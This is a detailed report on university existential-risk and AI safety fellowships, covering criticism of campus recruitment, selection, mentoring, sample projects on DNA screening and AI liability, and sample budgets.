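The organisers also all agreed that groups should hold frequent social events and reserve some activities for members. These were opinions, mostly from organisers whose groups had done well, and nobody compared groups that followed the advice with groups that didn't.

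The vote on reading is the easiest to act on. ERIC asked for more than two hours of reading before its first meeting, but the later organisers found that many students didn't read carefully at home, and recommended reading printed texts during the session. In a new group in Buenos Aires, however, most participants read the material beforehand but almost none did the exercises, so the organisers split each session between those who had prepared and those who needed a summary.

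The disagreement over research projects matters more for fellowships. Groups that had tried their own projects reported mixed results at best. Some organisers thought undergraduates would learn basic research skills better in a university laboratory or an outside mentoring programme, unless the group had skilled doctoral students. If they are right, a student group should offer only an introduction and help its members apply elsewhere.

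The vote against complete truthfulness may be less alarming than it looks, because the claim combined two questions. An organiser who didn't want to hide anything could still have voted no because gloomy posters put students off. The nearly unanimous vote to mention catastrophic risk in advertising supports this interpretation.

### The pressure to agree

The most serious complaint about these groups is that they reward students for reaching the expected conclusion. Banerjee (2023) made this complaint in *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, after resigning as president of Columbia University's effective altruism group. Three months after getting involved, Banerjee flew to San Francisco for a conference and a retreat, where almost everyone said AI safety was the most important problem, and came home believing it. People at later events approved of this belief without asking for reasons, but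 anyone who doubted the priority of AI had to explain why.

Banerjee then did something similar to others. When five participants named the most pressing problem at the end of an introductory course, two chose AI safety, two global health and one climate change. Banerjee encouraged the two who chose AI, neither of whom had any background in it, to apply for conferences and advanced courses, but did not follow up with the other three. Repeating this every term would produce a group in which nearly everyone agrees, even if no facilitator argued dishonestly.

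Retreats worried Banerjee most, because participants hear confident claims for several days with no time to check them and may not want to contradict their hosts. But Banerjee knew Columbia far better than other universities and suspected that the article overstated how much facilitators influence people. Those who stay may have held similar views before they came. Good arguments would also lead people to agree. Those who agreed got attention and those who disagreed got none, which is better evidence of a problem than the agreement itself.

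Money can add to the pressure. In a July 2023 Washington Post article, reprinted by Anchorage Daily News, Nitasha Tiku described an Open Philanthropy fellowship for student organisers. It paid undergraduates who led groups up to $80,000 a year, plus $14,500 towards health insurance, and their groups could claim up to $100,000 a year in expenses. Banerjee called the pay for running Columbia's group outrageous and said that it hadn't made the work more serious. A student with that income has a reason not to change their mind about the cause, though neither account shows that anyone stayed for the money.

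Tiku's main example was Stanford AI Alignment, a student group Gabriel Mukobi helped start in 2022. Mukobi published a plan to recruit widely and "funnel" the most promising students towards the field, while avoiding targeted outreach to "unaligned AI professors". About 100 students had completed the group's discussion courses by mid-2023. Edwards worried that the movement's online forums had begun to replace expert review and leave out "the academic world". Timnit Gebru, who formerly co-led Google's ethical AI team, objected that talk of extinction distracted from harms AI was already doing, such as racist mortgage decisions. Open Philanthropy's spokesman answered that both kinds of harm came from AI systems that don't behave as their programmers intended, and that other funders were neglecting the more speculative kind.

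The complaint has continued since the large stipends ended. 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026) interviewed Crystal Lin, a former co-president of the effective altruism group at the University of Toronto. Lin found it hard to introduce the ideas without implying that students should choose their careers accordingly, and quit because the role felt so "instrumental". At the University of Pennsylvania, Hazem Hassan had revived a group whose organisers had all graduated or gone on leave, some to work on AI safety. Hassan had planned to become an entrepreneur but was now considering AI safety instead, and repeated the usual argument for running a group, that persuading others multiplies one's own impact.

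### Replies, and campus groups in 2026

The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement's local groups, had already warned organisers about some of this. In *Some advice the CEA groups team gives to new university group organizers* (2022), McCurdy told them to admit when they didn't know an answer, avoid hard selling and accept that some people would leave. But McCurdy also recommended giving most attention to the members most willing to act on the ideas, and dividing time in proportion to likely impact. An organiser who already believes that AI matters most could follow that advice and still neglect the same three participants that Banerjee neglected. Offering everyone who finishes the course the same follow-up conversation would be an easy way to correct this.

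Jeyapragasan's position also seems to have shifted. In 2021, Jeyapragasan advised maximising the number of highly engaged members who were planning their careers around doing the most good. In the 2022 interview, which discussed an earlier critique, *Bad Omens in Current Community Building*, Jeyapragasan preferred that members think rigorously for themselves, and rejected saying whatever was most likely to persuade people to work on a particular problem. Jeyapragasan also admitted that this is hard for full-time students, who rarely have time to study every argument before they present it.

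After Banerjee's article, the head of the centre's groups team said that organisers now had to ask for a stipend instead of getting one by default, and that the centre held back part of the money until it had checked their work at the end of term. The centre was considering ending stipends altogether. The team's head, who had worked part-time jobs at university, pointed out that pay lets poorer students lead a group. Banerjee had suggested basing stipends on need for the same reason.

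The first reply to Banerjee on the EA Forum proposed giving AI safety its own movement, so that effective altruism groups could go back to asking which problems matter most. Another commenter objected that many people had come to AI safety through effective altruism and shouldn't have to leave it. The separation has largely happened on campuses, as the 2024 vote on shared social events suggests. It makes recruitment more honest, because students who join an AI safety group know its focus. But such a group is also less likely to ask whether students should build their careers around AI safety.

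In July 2025 Open Philanthropy handed the funding of student AI safety group organisers to Kairos, which had been founded the year before. Kairos's Pathfinder programme offers mentors and money for group expenses. Graduate students can also apply for a stipend, which suggests that undergraduates no longer get one. Kairos had only three staff in January 2026, but it has also taken over the Global Challenges Project, which runs workshops for students considering careers in AI safety and biosecurity. The 2024 organisers had concluded that most large groups did too little to reach professors, which was roughly the opposite of Mukobi's plan two years earlier.

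In July 2026, Chin and Rodskog (2026) announced an initiative to find founders for more university groups in *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, writing that dozens of top universities could sustain a group but had none. They cited a 2023 survey in which people working on catastrophic risks named university groups more often than any other influence on their careers. The survey could not include students whom a group had driven away, and following up with fellows later is a better test of such effects. Chin and Rodskog also wrote that it isn't uncommon for top talent to go from "vaguely interested student" to a full-time job in 6 to 12 months. They offered this as a reason to start more groups, but such a fast move leaves a student little time to look for the best arguments against the choice.

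## Selecting fellows, matching them with mentors and running the research weeks

Before writing a call for applications, organisers have to decide who may apply, how long the fellowship will last and which subjects it will cover. The Cambridge, Swiss, Stanford and London programmes differ in these choices and in how much work they require from applicants.

| | CERI, summer 2022 | CHERI, summer 2023 | SERI, summer 2026 | Pivotal, summer 2026 | ERA, winter 2027 |
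|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 weeks | 8 weeks | 10 weeks | 9 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Place | Cambridge | Geneva | Stanford campus | London | Cambridge |
| Applicants | Anyone, especially students | People from a wide range of subjects | Current Stanford students | Anyone aged 18 or over | Anyone aged 18 or over |
| Subjects | AI, biosecurity, nuclear war, climate and others | Global catastrophic risk, especially its governance | Nuclear war, pandemics, AI, climate | AI safety and governance; AI and biology | AI safety, AI governance, technical AI governance |
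| Time from deadline to first day | 13 weeks | 11 weeks | 13 weeks | 8 weeks | 18 weeks |
| Selection | Essay form, short interview | Tasks of 1 to 1.5 hours, 20-minute interview | Form, interview | Form, video interview, work task, personal interview | Two-hour form, two interviews, references |

### Open and closed admission

SERI has the strictest eligibility rules. Stanford University offered the 2026 places only to students who would still be enrolled the following year, so seniors could apply only if they were staying on for a master's degree. SERI recruited more widely in 2022, when it advertised on the EA Forum and at effective altruism conferences, and 21 of its 33 participants worked remotely. By 2025 it accepted only Stanford students.

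A closed programme does not need to arrange visas and can bring all its fellows into one building. It also turns away fewer applicants. Stanford's application system showed 164 active applications for the 2026 fellowship, about a quarter of the number CERI received in 2022.

The main argument for open admission is that the field is small and specialised. A campus may have a willing mentor on nuclear command systems but, in a given year, no student ready to work on them. Open rules don't guarantee a varied group, however. ERA accepted applications from any country in 2023, and 19 of its 31 fellows still came from the US or the UK. It also received applications from several people under 18, whom it would have struggled to hire legally, and from others it considered over-qualified.

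A new initiative with one or two staff is probably better off with closed admission at first. It can open admission once it has more good mentors than good local applicants.

### Eight weeks or twelve

*Research Manager (Talent Development Team)*, a job advertisement from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes a twelve-week fellowship. Fellows spend the first two weeks working out which project would be most valuable and the remaining ten carrying it out. In an eight-week programme like CHERI's, the same two-week search would leave six weeks for research.

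An eight-week programme, however, leaves students part of the summer for a job or rest. If the weekly cost per fellow is the same, the money that pays for ten fellows over twelve weeks would pay for fifteen over eight.

Pivotal and ERA have partly avoided the choice by offering extensions. *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)* (Häberli, Räuker and colleagues, 2026) offers strong projects up to six more months of funding, mentoring and desk space, and reports that about 90% of extensions in the previous cohort were approved. At that rate, the nine weeks are more like a trial period than a complete programme. Undergraduates who have to return to lectures in the autumn can't use a six-month extension, though, so the length of the core programme still matters for them. Ten weeks seems a reasonable compromise, since it allows two weeks of searching and eight of research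 within one summer.

### Recruiting in autumn or spring

Many students apply for summer finance internships the previous autumn. CERI set its 2022 deadline at 3 April, months after a strong candidate could have accepted a bank's offer. Some of these offers are "exploding", meaning they lapse unless the student accepts quickly. *EA orgs should accept summer 2023 interns by January* argues that students should be able to apply to companies and fellowships at the same time, so they can take the best offer without lying to anyone or breaking a promise.

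Shiralkar considered autumn recruitment for CERI but needed the time to double the size of the team, redesign the programme, compile project lists and write the form. Organisers also can't safely promise places before a funder has agreed to pay for them. *EA orgs should accept summer 2023 interns by January* suggests that programmes in this position could tell candidates how likely they are to get in, and make early offers to exceptional students who have another offer about to expire. In 2023, ERA similarly gave a faster review to every promising applicant who asked for one.

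One advantage of a late deadline is that people who discover the subject during the academic year can still apply. Someone who first heard about existential risk at SERI's symposium on 3 April 2026 had missed the deadline for that summer's fellowship by two weeks. An October deadline would exclude many more people. Organisers with secure funding could fill half their places in the winter and half in the spring.

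Late decisions can make it hard for fellows to get visas in time. Pivotal promised its summer 2026 decisions by 22 May for a start on 29 June, which gave a fellow from abroad little more than five weeks to get permission to enter Britain and find somewhere to live. ERA set a deadline of 13 September 2026 for its January programme and planned to make offers as soon as it found suitable people.

This kind of rolling review helps applicants who need a quick decision, but it may not spread out the reviewers' work much. In 2023, ERA's application form was open for 22 days, and more than half the applications arrived in the last three.

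ERA and Pivotal now recruit more than once a year, so the choice of season matters less to them. ERA closed its summer 2026 call on 12 April, five months before the deadline for its winter call. Pivotal had a November deadline for a cohort that started in February 2026. People who miss one round can apply to the next if they are free during term.

### 650 applications for 24 places

Based on its 2022 figures, CERI admitted one applicant in 27 and rejected at least 626 applications. That summer, SERI admitted about one in ten, from roughly 325 applications, and CHERI about one in four, from roughly 80. Publicity partly explains the difference, since CERI also paid for social media advertisements.

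CERI selected fellows mainly through an application form with essay questions. Two people marked each form without knowing who had written it. Even at ten minutes per reading, the marking would have taken more than 200 hours.

Shiralkar wanted the form to teach applicants as well as test them, so that even those who failed would gain something. They had to look into the research field and organise their own thoughts about it. While applications were still open, at least five of the 650 applicants said that the form had inspired or taught them, although CERI doesn't seem to have asked the others.

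CERI's application form was supposed to take about two hours. At that rate, unsuccessful applicants spent some 1,250 hours on it in total, as much as three people work in a ten-week fellowship. The true figure was probably higher. ERA also told applicants in 2023 to spend no more than two hours on its form, but the 17 accepted fellows who answered a survey had spent 6.8 hours on average, and one had spent 20. If CERI's unsuccessful applicants took equally long, they spent more than 4,000 hours, the equivalent of ten fellowships. That estimate is likely to be too high, because successful applicants may have spent longer on the form than most.

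Readers commenting on Shiralkar's announcement of ERA disagreed about the time applications took. One proposed a short first round, and estimated that a 20-minute form would have saved 87 hours for the weakest fifth of applicants alone. This reader knew people who had spent more than five hours on such forms and were frustrated that they never found out what their applications lacked. A former applicant, who acknowledged a possible bias because they had been accepted, replied that writing a proposal had turned a vague idea into a definite one and would have been worth the hours even without a place.

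Both were probably right about the applicants they had in mind. Students who already have a research idea gain from writing it down, but those who misunderstand the question gain little unless somebody explains the mistake. The former applicant thought that individual feedback would take a staff member a few hundred hours. But at ERA the following year, only 23 people asked for feedback, and 19 of them got it. More would surely have asked if ERA had invited everyone to, but staff would still have time to write a few lines to each person who reached the interviews.

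An organiser can also teach people without making them apply. CERI made introductions to its main subjects and a set of research ideas on nuclear risk available to anyone.

### Shorter forms and longer shortlists

Pivotal has shortened its application form. In 2026 the main part was meant to take most people less than an hour, plus 15 to 30 minutes for each mentor they applied to. Only shortlisted candidates then did a video interview, a mentor-specific task and a personal interview. CHERI (2023) also kept its first stage short and promised decisions within two weeks of the deadline.

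Shorter forms don't necessarily reduce the total time that applicants spend. Pivotal admits about 3% of applicants, or one in 33. If each spends an hour and a half applying, that makes about 50 hours per place, almost the same as at CERI if its form really took two hours. Someone who applies to three Pivotal mentors may spend two and a half hours. Still, Pivotal gives the longest tasks to people who have a real chance of a place, which is fairer.

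ERA still asks applicants for short essays that should take about two hours, and it interviews roughly the top fifth of applicants. It contacts referees only for those who reach a second, shorter interview. GovAI follows its written round with an automated assessment of about 20 minutes, according to its *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*.

### What interviews add

ERA's account of its 2023 selection is the most detailed. ERA received 631 applications from 556 people, some of whom applied in more than one subject, and interviewed 80. In interviews of about half an hour, the research manager for each subject asked every candidate the same questions. ERA then combined the scores, giving the application form a weight of five and the interview three.

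Suppose both scores are out of ten. A candidate with 8 for the form and 4 for the interview would get (5 × 8 + 3 × 4) ÷ 8, or 6.5. A candidate with 6 and 8 would get 6.75 and finish ahead. ERA's interviews changed the order considerably, which persuaded it that they were worth doing. The change shows that the interviews measured something different from the form, but not that they picked better researchers, because ERA couldn't see how the people it rejected would have done. The interviews took about 40 hours in total, which was little compared with the marking.

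ERA would have preferred one person to mark every applicant's answer to the first question, another to mark the second, and so on. This makes scores easier to compare and prevents a good first answer from affecting how the marker scores the next. But it means waiting until the deadline has passed, so organisers who want to review applications on a rolling basis and make early offers would have to accept less consistent marks.

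ERA chose not to ask applicants what they would do in the summer if it rejected them, because the question would have given them a reason to make their alternatives sound worse. But a place does more good for someone who has no other way into research. CHERI partly accounted for this in 2022 by deliberately choosing a number of applicants who knew little about existential risk. An organiser could do the same by reserving a few places for newcomers, without asking anyone about their other plans.

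### Choosing a project and finding a mentor

CERI settled projects and mentors after making offers. ERA did the same in 2023, and its *Apply Now* scheduled this work for April and May. ERA still matches fellows with mentors after acceptance. Pivotal Research began in a similar way. In 2024 its applicants submitted a preliminary proposal, and its research managers helped those who were accepted improve it and find a mentor.

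Pivotal (2025) reversed the order, so applicants now choose from a list of mentors who have already said what they want to work on, and selection includes the mentor's own task. Pivotal made this change so that projects would have a sensible scope from the start. Häberli and colleagues add that a good match with a particular mentor can matter more than an applicant's general background.

Under the newer system, no fellow arrives without a mentor. But it limits projects to subjects the mentors care about, and gives fellows less practice at finding their own question, which is a large part of a researcher's job. Pivotal seems to recognise this, as it recommended ERA to people who would rather have someone match them. A first-time organiser with few mentors should probably copy Pivotal, because there may be nobody to supervise a project outside those mentors' fields.

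Choosing a project's scope is difficult under either system. In the 2022 Cambridge programme, one fellow tried to predict how AI would change state surveillance around the world over the next 15 years. Others took much narrower questions, such as how to detect disease outbreaks sooner in West Africa. A broad question can make a good first project if the fellow wants to learn the field, but it is harder to tell when the project is finished.

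### Mentors and research managers

As Räuker and Futerman explained after ERA's 2023 programme, the mentor helps to adjust the project's scope, discusses the research and comments on the results. The research manager helps to choose the fellow and find the mentor, then tracks progress, deals with obstacles and steps in when fellow and mentor aren't communicating well.

This is how much time ERA's managers spent on each fellow:

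| Task | Time per fellow |
|---|---|
| Discussing the purpose of the project and reading plans | 2 to 5 hours, mostly before the start |
| Weekly meeting, with preparation | 1.5 hours a week |
| Comments on drafts, code and important emails | Up to 30 minutes a week, plus 1 to 2 hours at the end |
| Careers and wider ideas about risk | Up to 1 hour a week |
| Chance conversations and messages | Up to 1.5 hours a week |

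These figures come to between 1.5 and 4.5 hours a week per fellow. A manager with eight fellows would need at least 12 hours a week, and as many as 36 if all of them wanted a lot of help. *AI Research Managers, Technical, Governance, or Technical AI Governance*, a 2026 advertisement for a part-time post, specifies five to eight projects per manager. GovAI's *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)* specifies weekly meetings with 10 to 15 fellows. If a manager with 15 fellows prepared for meetings as ERA's managers did, the meetings and preparation alone would fill about half the week. That would leave much less time for chance conversations, which some ERA fellows considered the most valuable part.

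Fellows generally rated ERA's managers highly, though not everyone answered the survey. Most found it more useful to discuss the substance of their research with their mentor than with their manager. Some thought the managers were too junior, and linked this to last-minute messages and a disorganised search for mentors.

More experienced people are hard to hire. *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract* (2026), written by someone who had managed six research groups, cites a director of MATS, a large AI safety training programme, as saying that the field is short of research managers. It also recommends that researchers do the job for about three months, partly to learn how several mentors work. But someone who takes the job mainly to advance a research career may not be the best choice. *Advice for budding research managers coaches after 6 months* says that a manager should above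 all enjoy helping people, and can pick up the technical knowledge later.

### Noticing a bad match

A research manager who sets weekly goals with a fellow can compare the plan with the result in weeks two and three. One missed goal is weak evidence of a problem, because beginners often expect to write a section in a day or plan to reuse code that turns out not to exist. Two missed goals in a row should prompt a conversation, especially if the fellow is still waiting for the mentor's comments, can't explain what the mentor wants, or has a research question that grows broader each week.

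Shiralkar designed the template for ERA's second weekly meeting to bring such things up early. The manager asks how the fellow's goals have changed since the start, leaves time for whatever the fellow wants to discuss, and agrees with the fellow on specific tasks for the following week. They also discuss the midpoint presentation, for which the fellow will need a question that other people can understand.

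A fellow may be badly matched with their manager. One ERA fellow in 2023 had different ambitions for the project from their manager's, and another felt that their manager wasn't very invested in the work, apparently because the two saw the world differently. Neither case did serious damage, but ERA wanted to notice the second kind sooner. Fellows are unlikely to raise this in a weekly meeting with their manager, so they need someone else to talk to.

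If the trouble is with the mentor, the manager can arrange a joint meeting with the fellow and mentor, which several ERA fellows wanted more often. The manager can also narrow the research question or bring in a second mentor. These steps are easier in week three than in week five, when an eight-week fellowship has only three weeks left. Some programmes reduce the risk by giving projects more than one mentor from the start. *CERI Research Symposium Presentations (incl. Youtube links)* (Aldred, 2022) lists 19 projects, six of which had more than one mentor.

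### Talks, discussion and time to work

Fellows also need to learn about the field outside their own project. ERA began its 2023 programme with a two-day workshop on the history, ethics and methods of existential-risk research, and held 34 events with speakers over the eight weeks. Newcomers got the most out of the opening workshop. Some fellows changed their research question because of it, which is a reason to hold it before anyone has settled on a plan.

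On average, the fellows rated their gain in knowledge 8.4 out of 10 and their gain in research skills 7.1. Many wanted training in the methods their projects required. Such training is hard to provide for a mixed group, because someone studying treaties and someone studying the mathematics of AI agents need different skills. The most common complaint about organisation was that events simply appeared in the calendar. One fellow gave the events 9 for quality and 2 for organisation.

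ERA had planned to replace talks with networking later in the summer, but by then fellows wanted to work on their research, and August was a bad month for events. Organisers elsewhere could hold most talks in the first three weeks and keep the last three nearly free of events.

The speakers disagreed with one another, and some were critical of effective altruism. ERA also told fellows in writing that it had no official position on most questions, and asked them to report any pressure to adopt a particular view. This was a sensible precaution after the complaints about campus groups, though a fellow who hopes for a job or a reference from the organisers might still hesitate to disagree with them.

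### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories can order custom DNA from companies. This speeds up work on vaccines and medicines, but someone could also use it to recreate a dangerous pathogen. Companies can reduce the danger by screening orders. In summer 2022 two CERI fellows, Hanna Pálya and Oscar Delaney, investigated whether the existing guidance on screening was technically feasible.

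The fellows had two mentors. Lalitha Sundaram worked in the same city as them, at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), and Becky Mackelprang worked at the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), a US research organisation. Mackelprang had just edited EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), which recommended changes to the US government guidance the fellows were studying. It came out in April, about three months before the fellowship began.

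According to CSER, Pálya and Delaney reviewed the methods companies were using or developing and compared two of them: checking an order against a list, and using machine learning to predict what the ordered DNA would do. The comparison is directly relevant to policy because a government can reasonably require only what companies are able to do, and an inspector can verify a match with a list more easily than a prediction.

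The question suited a ten-week project because the guidance already existed, the number of methods was limited, and two people could share the reading. The pair presented the work on 5 September, nine weeks after they started, and wrote a policy briefing. An academic review was still in preparation when CSER described the project.

Feasibility is only part of the policy problem. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how private organisations in the United States developed screening software in the mid-2000s, which companies used voluntarily. According to *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026), only a small fraction of the more than 700 known suppliers worldwide publicly show that they screen orders. Many suppliers, particularly in poorer countries,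 have no legal duty to screen, often because their governments haven't yet considered the matter. Improving existing guidance does little for countries that have none, so a fellow taking up the subject now might do better to study how their governments could introduce screening.

Work on pathogens also raises information hazards, which are true facts that could help someone do harm. CERI kept five of the 19 talks on Aldred's list off its public channel, possibly for this reason, although the talk on DNA screening was public. Before the project starts, organisers and the mentor should agree on who will read the drafts and decide what to publish.

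Aldred wrote that CERI cared more about training researchers than about what they produced in one summer. By that standard, the project would have been worthwhile even without the briefing, because Pálya and Delaney had practised reviewing a technical field and presenting their conclusions.

### A paper on liability in nine weeks

A fellow with a legal background joined Pivotal in early 2025, before it introduced the mentor-first system, and later described the experience in *My reflections on doing a research fellowship*. The fellow studied how British liability law, which decides who must pay for harm, should apply to companies that develop AI.

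The offer came in December and the programme started in February. The fellow and a research manager spent the time between looking for a mentor, but three or four suitable people weren't available and the search succeeded only shortly before the start. The mentor suggested papers to read while the fellow drew up possible questions. This search would be unnecessary under the present system, but a specialist in British liability law might not find a suitable mentor on the list.

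The fellow spent the first three weeks narrowing the subject, writing outlines and sending short documents to outside experts, with a note saying that each would take 15 to 20 minutes to read. In weekly meetings, the mentor helped the fellow make sense of the experts' comments. The research manager, who wasn't an expert in the subject, checked whether the plan and the use of time were realistic.

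From the third week to the sixth, the fellow wrote drafts and showed them to others. In regular sessions, three fellows at a time presented their work or handed out a draft for the rest to criticise. Most of the others weren't lawyers, so they could point out where the explanation of the law was unclear. The fellow spent the last three weeks rewriting and had the paper ready by the end of the programme.

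Most of the other fellows finished their projects afterwards, and *My reflections on doing a research fellowship* concludes that nobody should feel obliged to finish in nine weeks. The fellow also regretted putting off job applications until there was a completed paper to show, and advised others to start them early in the programme.

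## What a fellowship costs

A fellowship can cost more than four times what its fellows receive in stipends. The rest pays for housing, meals, travel, visas, mentors, research managers, an office and the staff who organise the programme, and a careful budget also includes a reserve. Organisers have to estimate these costs when they apply for a grant, often before they have run a programme.

### Stipends and housing

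In 2020, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) offered $7,500 for each student project and expected to support 10 to 20 of them, according to The Stanford Daily. The stipends would have cost $75,000 to $150,000 in total. For summer 2026, SERI paid $8,000, an increase of 7% over six years in which prices rose much faster.

Pay has gone up more in Britain. Pivotal Research offered £5,000 for nine weeks in mid-2025. A year later, it advertised £6,000 for the same length of time, or £8,000 for senior fellows.

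| Programme | Stipend or salary | Per week | Other support |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERI, summer 2022 | £5,600 for 10 weeks | £560 | Free college room, food, travel |
| ERA, summer 2023 | £4,800 for 8 weeks | £600 | Free room, meals in working hours, travel |
| SERI, summer 2026 | $8,000 for 10 weeks | $800 | Working space |
| Pivotal, summer 2026 | £6,000 or £8,000 for 9 weeks | £667 or £889 | £2,000 towards housing for fellows from outside London; travel, weekday meals, computing |
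| ERA, winter 2027 | £10,000 for 10 weeks | £1,000 | Meals in working hours, travel, visa support |

The ERA figure for 2023 is a salary of £31,200 a year, paid pro rata for eight weeks. For 2027, ERA offers £400 a week more but no longer lists free housing. This may be partly because Cambridge colleges have empty rooms in summer but are full of students in January. Fellows who can find a room for less than £400 a week will still be better off, at least before inflation, but those who can't, or who have to sign a six-month lease, may not be.

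### Mentors and staff

Mentors cost little compared with everyone else. CERI offered them £40 an hour in 2022, according to its *Mentor Interest Form for the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative Summer Research Fellowship*. A mentor who spent an hour a week meeting a fellow and another hour reading drafts would have earned £800 over ten weeks.

Research managers cost much more. ERA's *Join the Team* (2025) advertised salaries of £62,000 to £75,000 a year, pro rata, for managers who would each oversee up to 15 fellows. The managers' contracts would run for about six months, because they would also assess applications and find mentors before the fellows arrived. A programme manager would earn £45,158 to £70,000, and an operations associate, who arranges visas, rooms, travel and payments, would earn £40,320 to £45,320.

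### The cost per fellow at ERA

Open Philanthropy recommended £661,720 for ERA's 2023 programme, which accepted 31 fellows. That is about £21,300 per fellow, less than a quarter of which went to the fellow's salary.

An older version of the grant record gives £815,760, or about £26,300 per fellow. Open Philanthropy reduced the amount in April 2025, long after the programme had ended. The most likely reason is that ERA hadn't needed all the money, so the lower figure is probably closer to what the programme cost.

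Even so, the true cost of eight weeks in Cambridge may differ from £21,300. It was higher if another donor contributed, and lower if the grant also paid staff for the rest of the year or left money for the following summer. ERA also got some valuable help free or nearly free. It acknowledged that it could hold so many events only because speakers were generous with their time, and many events were online and cost almost nothing.

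The number of fellows is also uncertain. *Aspiring existential risk researchers complete summer fellowship programme* (Trinity College, Cambridge, 2023) reported that all 31 came to Cambridge. But ERA had planned for about 20 and accepted some remote fellows because it couldn't host everyone. It later said it had brought together 24 researchers. If the other seven worked remotely and cost £10,000 each in pay and supervision, the 24 in Cambridge cost about £24,700 each.

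The cost per fellow can't be calculated this way for the other years. Good Ventures' *Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative* lists $509,543 for CERI's summer programme, but EA Forum gives Open Philanthropy's total support for the fellowship as nearly $750,000 by July 2022. CERI had hoped to accept 20 to 30 fellows, and the number usually given, 24, comes from a reader's comment. Open Philanthropy recommended £809,000 for 2024, but ERA (2024) announced that summer's fellowship without giving the number of places. Open Philanthropy's *ERA AI Fellowships 2025* lists the next grant as £1,876,458, which paid for two fellowships and a conference.

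Some programmes are much cheaper. Open Philanthropy recommended £21,200 for the whole of Cambridge AI Safety Labs, which paired students with experienced supervisors for several weeks. ERA spent about that much on one fellow. CHERI's first summer cost about $3,400 a student. A programme can keep its costs this low if the students already live nearby and the organisers work for little or nothing, but it may be hard to find organisers willing to do that every year.

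### A sample budget for 20 fellows

The following budget is for a ten-week programme in a British university town. It uses the advertised rates for stipends, mentors and staff. The other prices are rough assumptions, which an organiser should replace with local quotes.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stipends | £6,000 each, ERA's weekly rate in 2023 | £120,000 |
| Housing | £250 a week each | £50,000 |
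| Meals | £15 a day each for 50 working days | £15,000 |
| Travel | £500 each on average | £10,000 |
| Visas | £500 each for 14 fellows from abroad | £7,000 |
| Mentors | 2 hours a week per fellow at £40 an hour | £16,000 |
| Research managers | Two for six months, at £68,500 a year each | £68,500 |
| Other staff | One programme manager and one operations associate for six months, in the middle of ERA's pay ranges | £50,200 |
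| Employer's costs | 15% of salaries for tax and pensions | £17,800 |
| Office | 24 desks at £750 each for the ten weeks | £18,000 |
| Computing and events | £500 per fellow | £10,000 |
| Reserve | 10% of everything above | £38,250 |
| **Total** | | **£420,750** |

This comes to about £21,000 per fellow. The close match with ERA's 2023 figure is partly coincidence, because ERA's programme was two weeks shorter and had seven research managers. The budget leaves out insurance and any fiscal sponsor's fee. If a university receives the grant, its overhead is an additional cost.

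A programme with many technical AI projects should budget more for computing. Extensions are a bigger financial risk. At Pivotal's basic weekly rate, another six months would cost about £17,300 in stipend alone, nearly three times what the fellow received for the original nine weeks. An organiser who wants to offer extensions needs a separate grant for them.

Dropping the housing, or moving the programme online, would change the total as follows.

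| Version | Total | Per fellow |
|---|---|---|
| In person, with free housing | £420,750 | £21,000 |
| In person, no housing, same stipend | £365,750 | £18,300 |
| In person, no housing, £10,000 stipend | £453,750 | £22,700 |
| Online, same stipend | £310,750 | £15,500 |

Dropping the housing saves 13%, but fellows who have to rent a room at £250 a week would spend £2,500 of their £6,000 stipend on rent. Raising the stipend to £10,000 to make up for this costs more than providing the rooms. The higher stipend does save staff the work of finding rooms and lets fellows choose where to live, and it gives a large bonus to those who already live in the town.

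The online version has no housing, meals, travel, visas or office, but still costs about three-quarters as much as the original because the fellows need the same stipends and supervision. It also gives up the contact with other fellows that many of ERA's 2023 fellows rated among the most important parts of the programme. ERA's remote fellows seemed to gain a lot from its events, so online places are worth offering to people who can't travel, but moving everyone else online is a poor way to save money.

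### How much to pay

The best argument for generous pay is that some students can't afford to spend the summer on a badly paid fellowship. A student who has to save £2,000 before the autumn will take a job in a warehouse or a bank instead, however good the mentor is, while one whose parents cover the rent can accept almost any stipend. Professionals, whom ERA now wants to attract, may have to give up a salary while still paying a mortgage.

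CERI paid well by the standards of student research. In summer 2022, the University of Cambridge's *Philippa Fawcett Internship Programme*, which placed students in mathematics research groups, offered up to £3,000 for eight to ten weeks. CERI paid nearly twice as much that summer and also provided a room and food. This gave mathematics students a good reason to apply even if they had no particular interest in human extinction.

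Organisers may worry that applicants who come for the money will lose interest in the subject after the summer, and that large numbers of them will make more work for the people assessing applications. The first worry can be overstated, because a student who applies for the money can still become interested, and the programmes say they want newcomers. None of the programmes seems to have checked whether better-paid cohorts were less committed. Pivotal could start by comparing its applicants before and after its recent pay rise.

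Pay that depends on fellows' circumstances would meet much of the need at a lower cost. Pivotal partly does this by giving its £2,000 for housing only to fellows from outside London. An organiser could also pay everyone a moderate stipend and set aside a fund for fellows with children, debts or rent to pay at home. But fellows would have to disclose their finances, which some would rather not do, and someone would have to judge the requests.

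### More fellows or more supervision

The sample budget of £420,750 pays for 20 fellows, with one research manager for every ten. If managers can work part-time, the same money would pay for 16 fellows with one manager for every five, or 21 with one for every fifteen. Going from ten to fifteen fellows per manager would create only one extra place, because every new fellow also needs a stipend, a room and a desk.

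Such a small gain is hardly worth the loss of supervision. The choice between 16 and 20 fellows is harder. ERA had about one manager for every four or five fellows in 2023, and fellows mostly rated the managers highly, but the programme didn't compare these fellows with a group that had less help. Beginners probably need the closer supervision. A programme for experienced researchers could work with ten fellows per manager and use the money saved for four more places.

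### When the grant comes late

A late grant delays offers to fellows and the hiring of staff. Suppose a programme starts on 1 July and the funder decides on 31 March. Even if the organisers open applications the next day, keep them open for three weeks and make offers 16 days after they close, as quickly as ERA did in 2023, fellows will not hear until about 8 May. They then have less than eight weeks to get a visa, book travel and leave a job or a flat. People who need no visa can manage this easily, so a late grant tends to produce a more local group of fellows, regardless of the aims of the selection rules.

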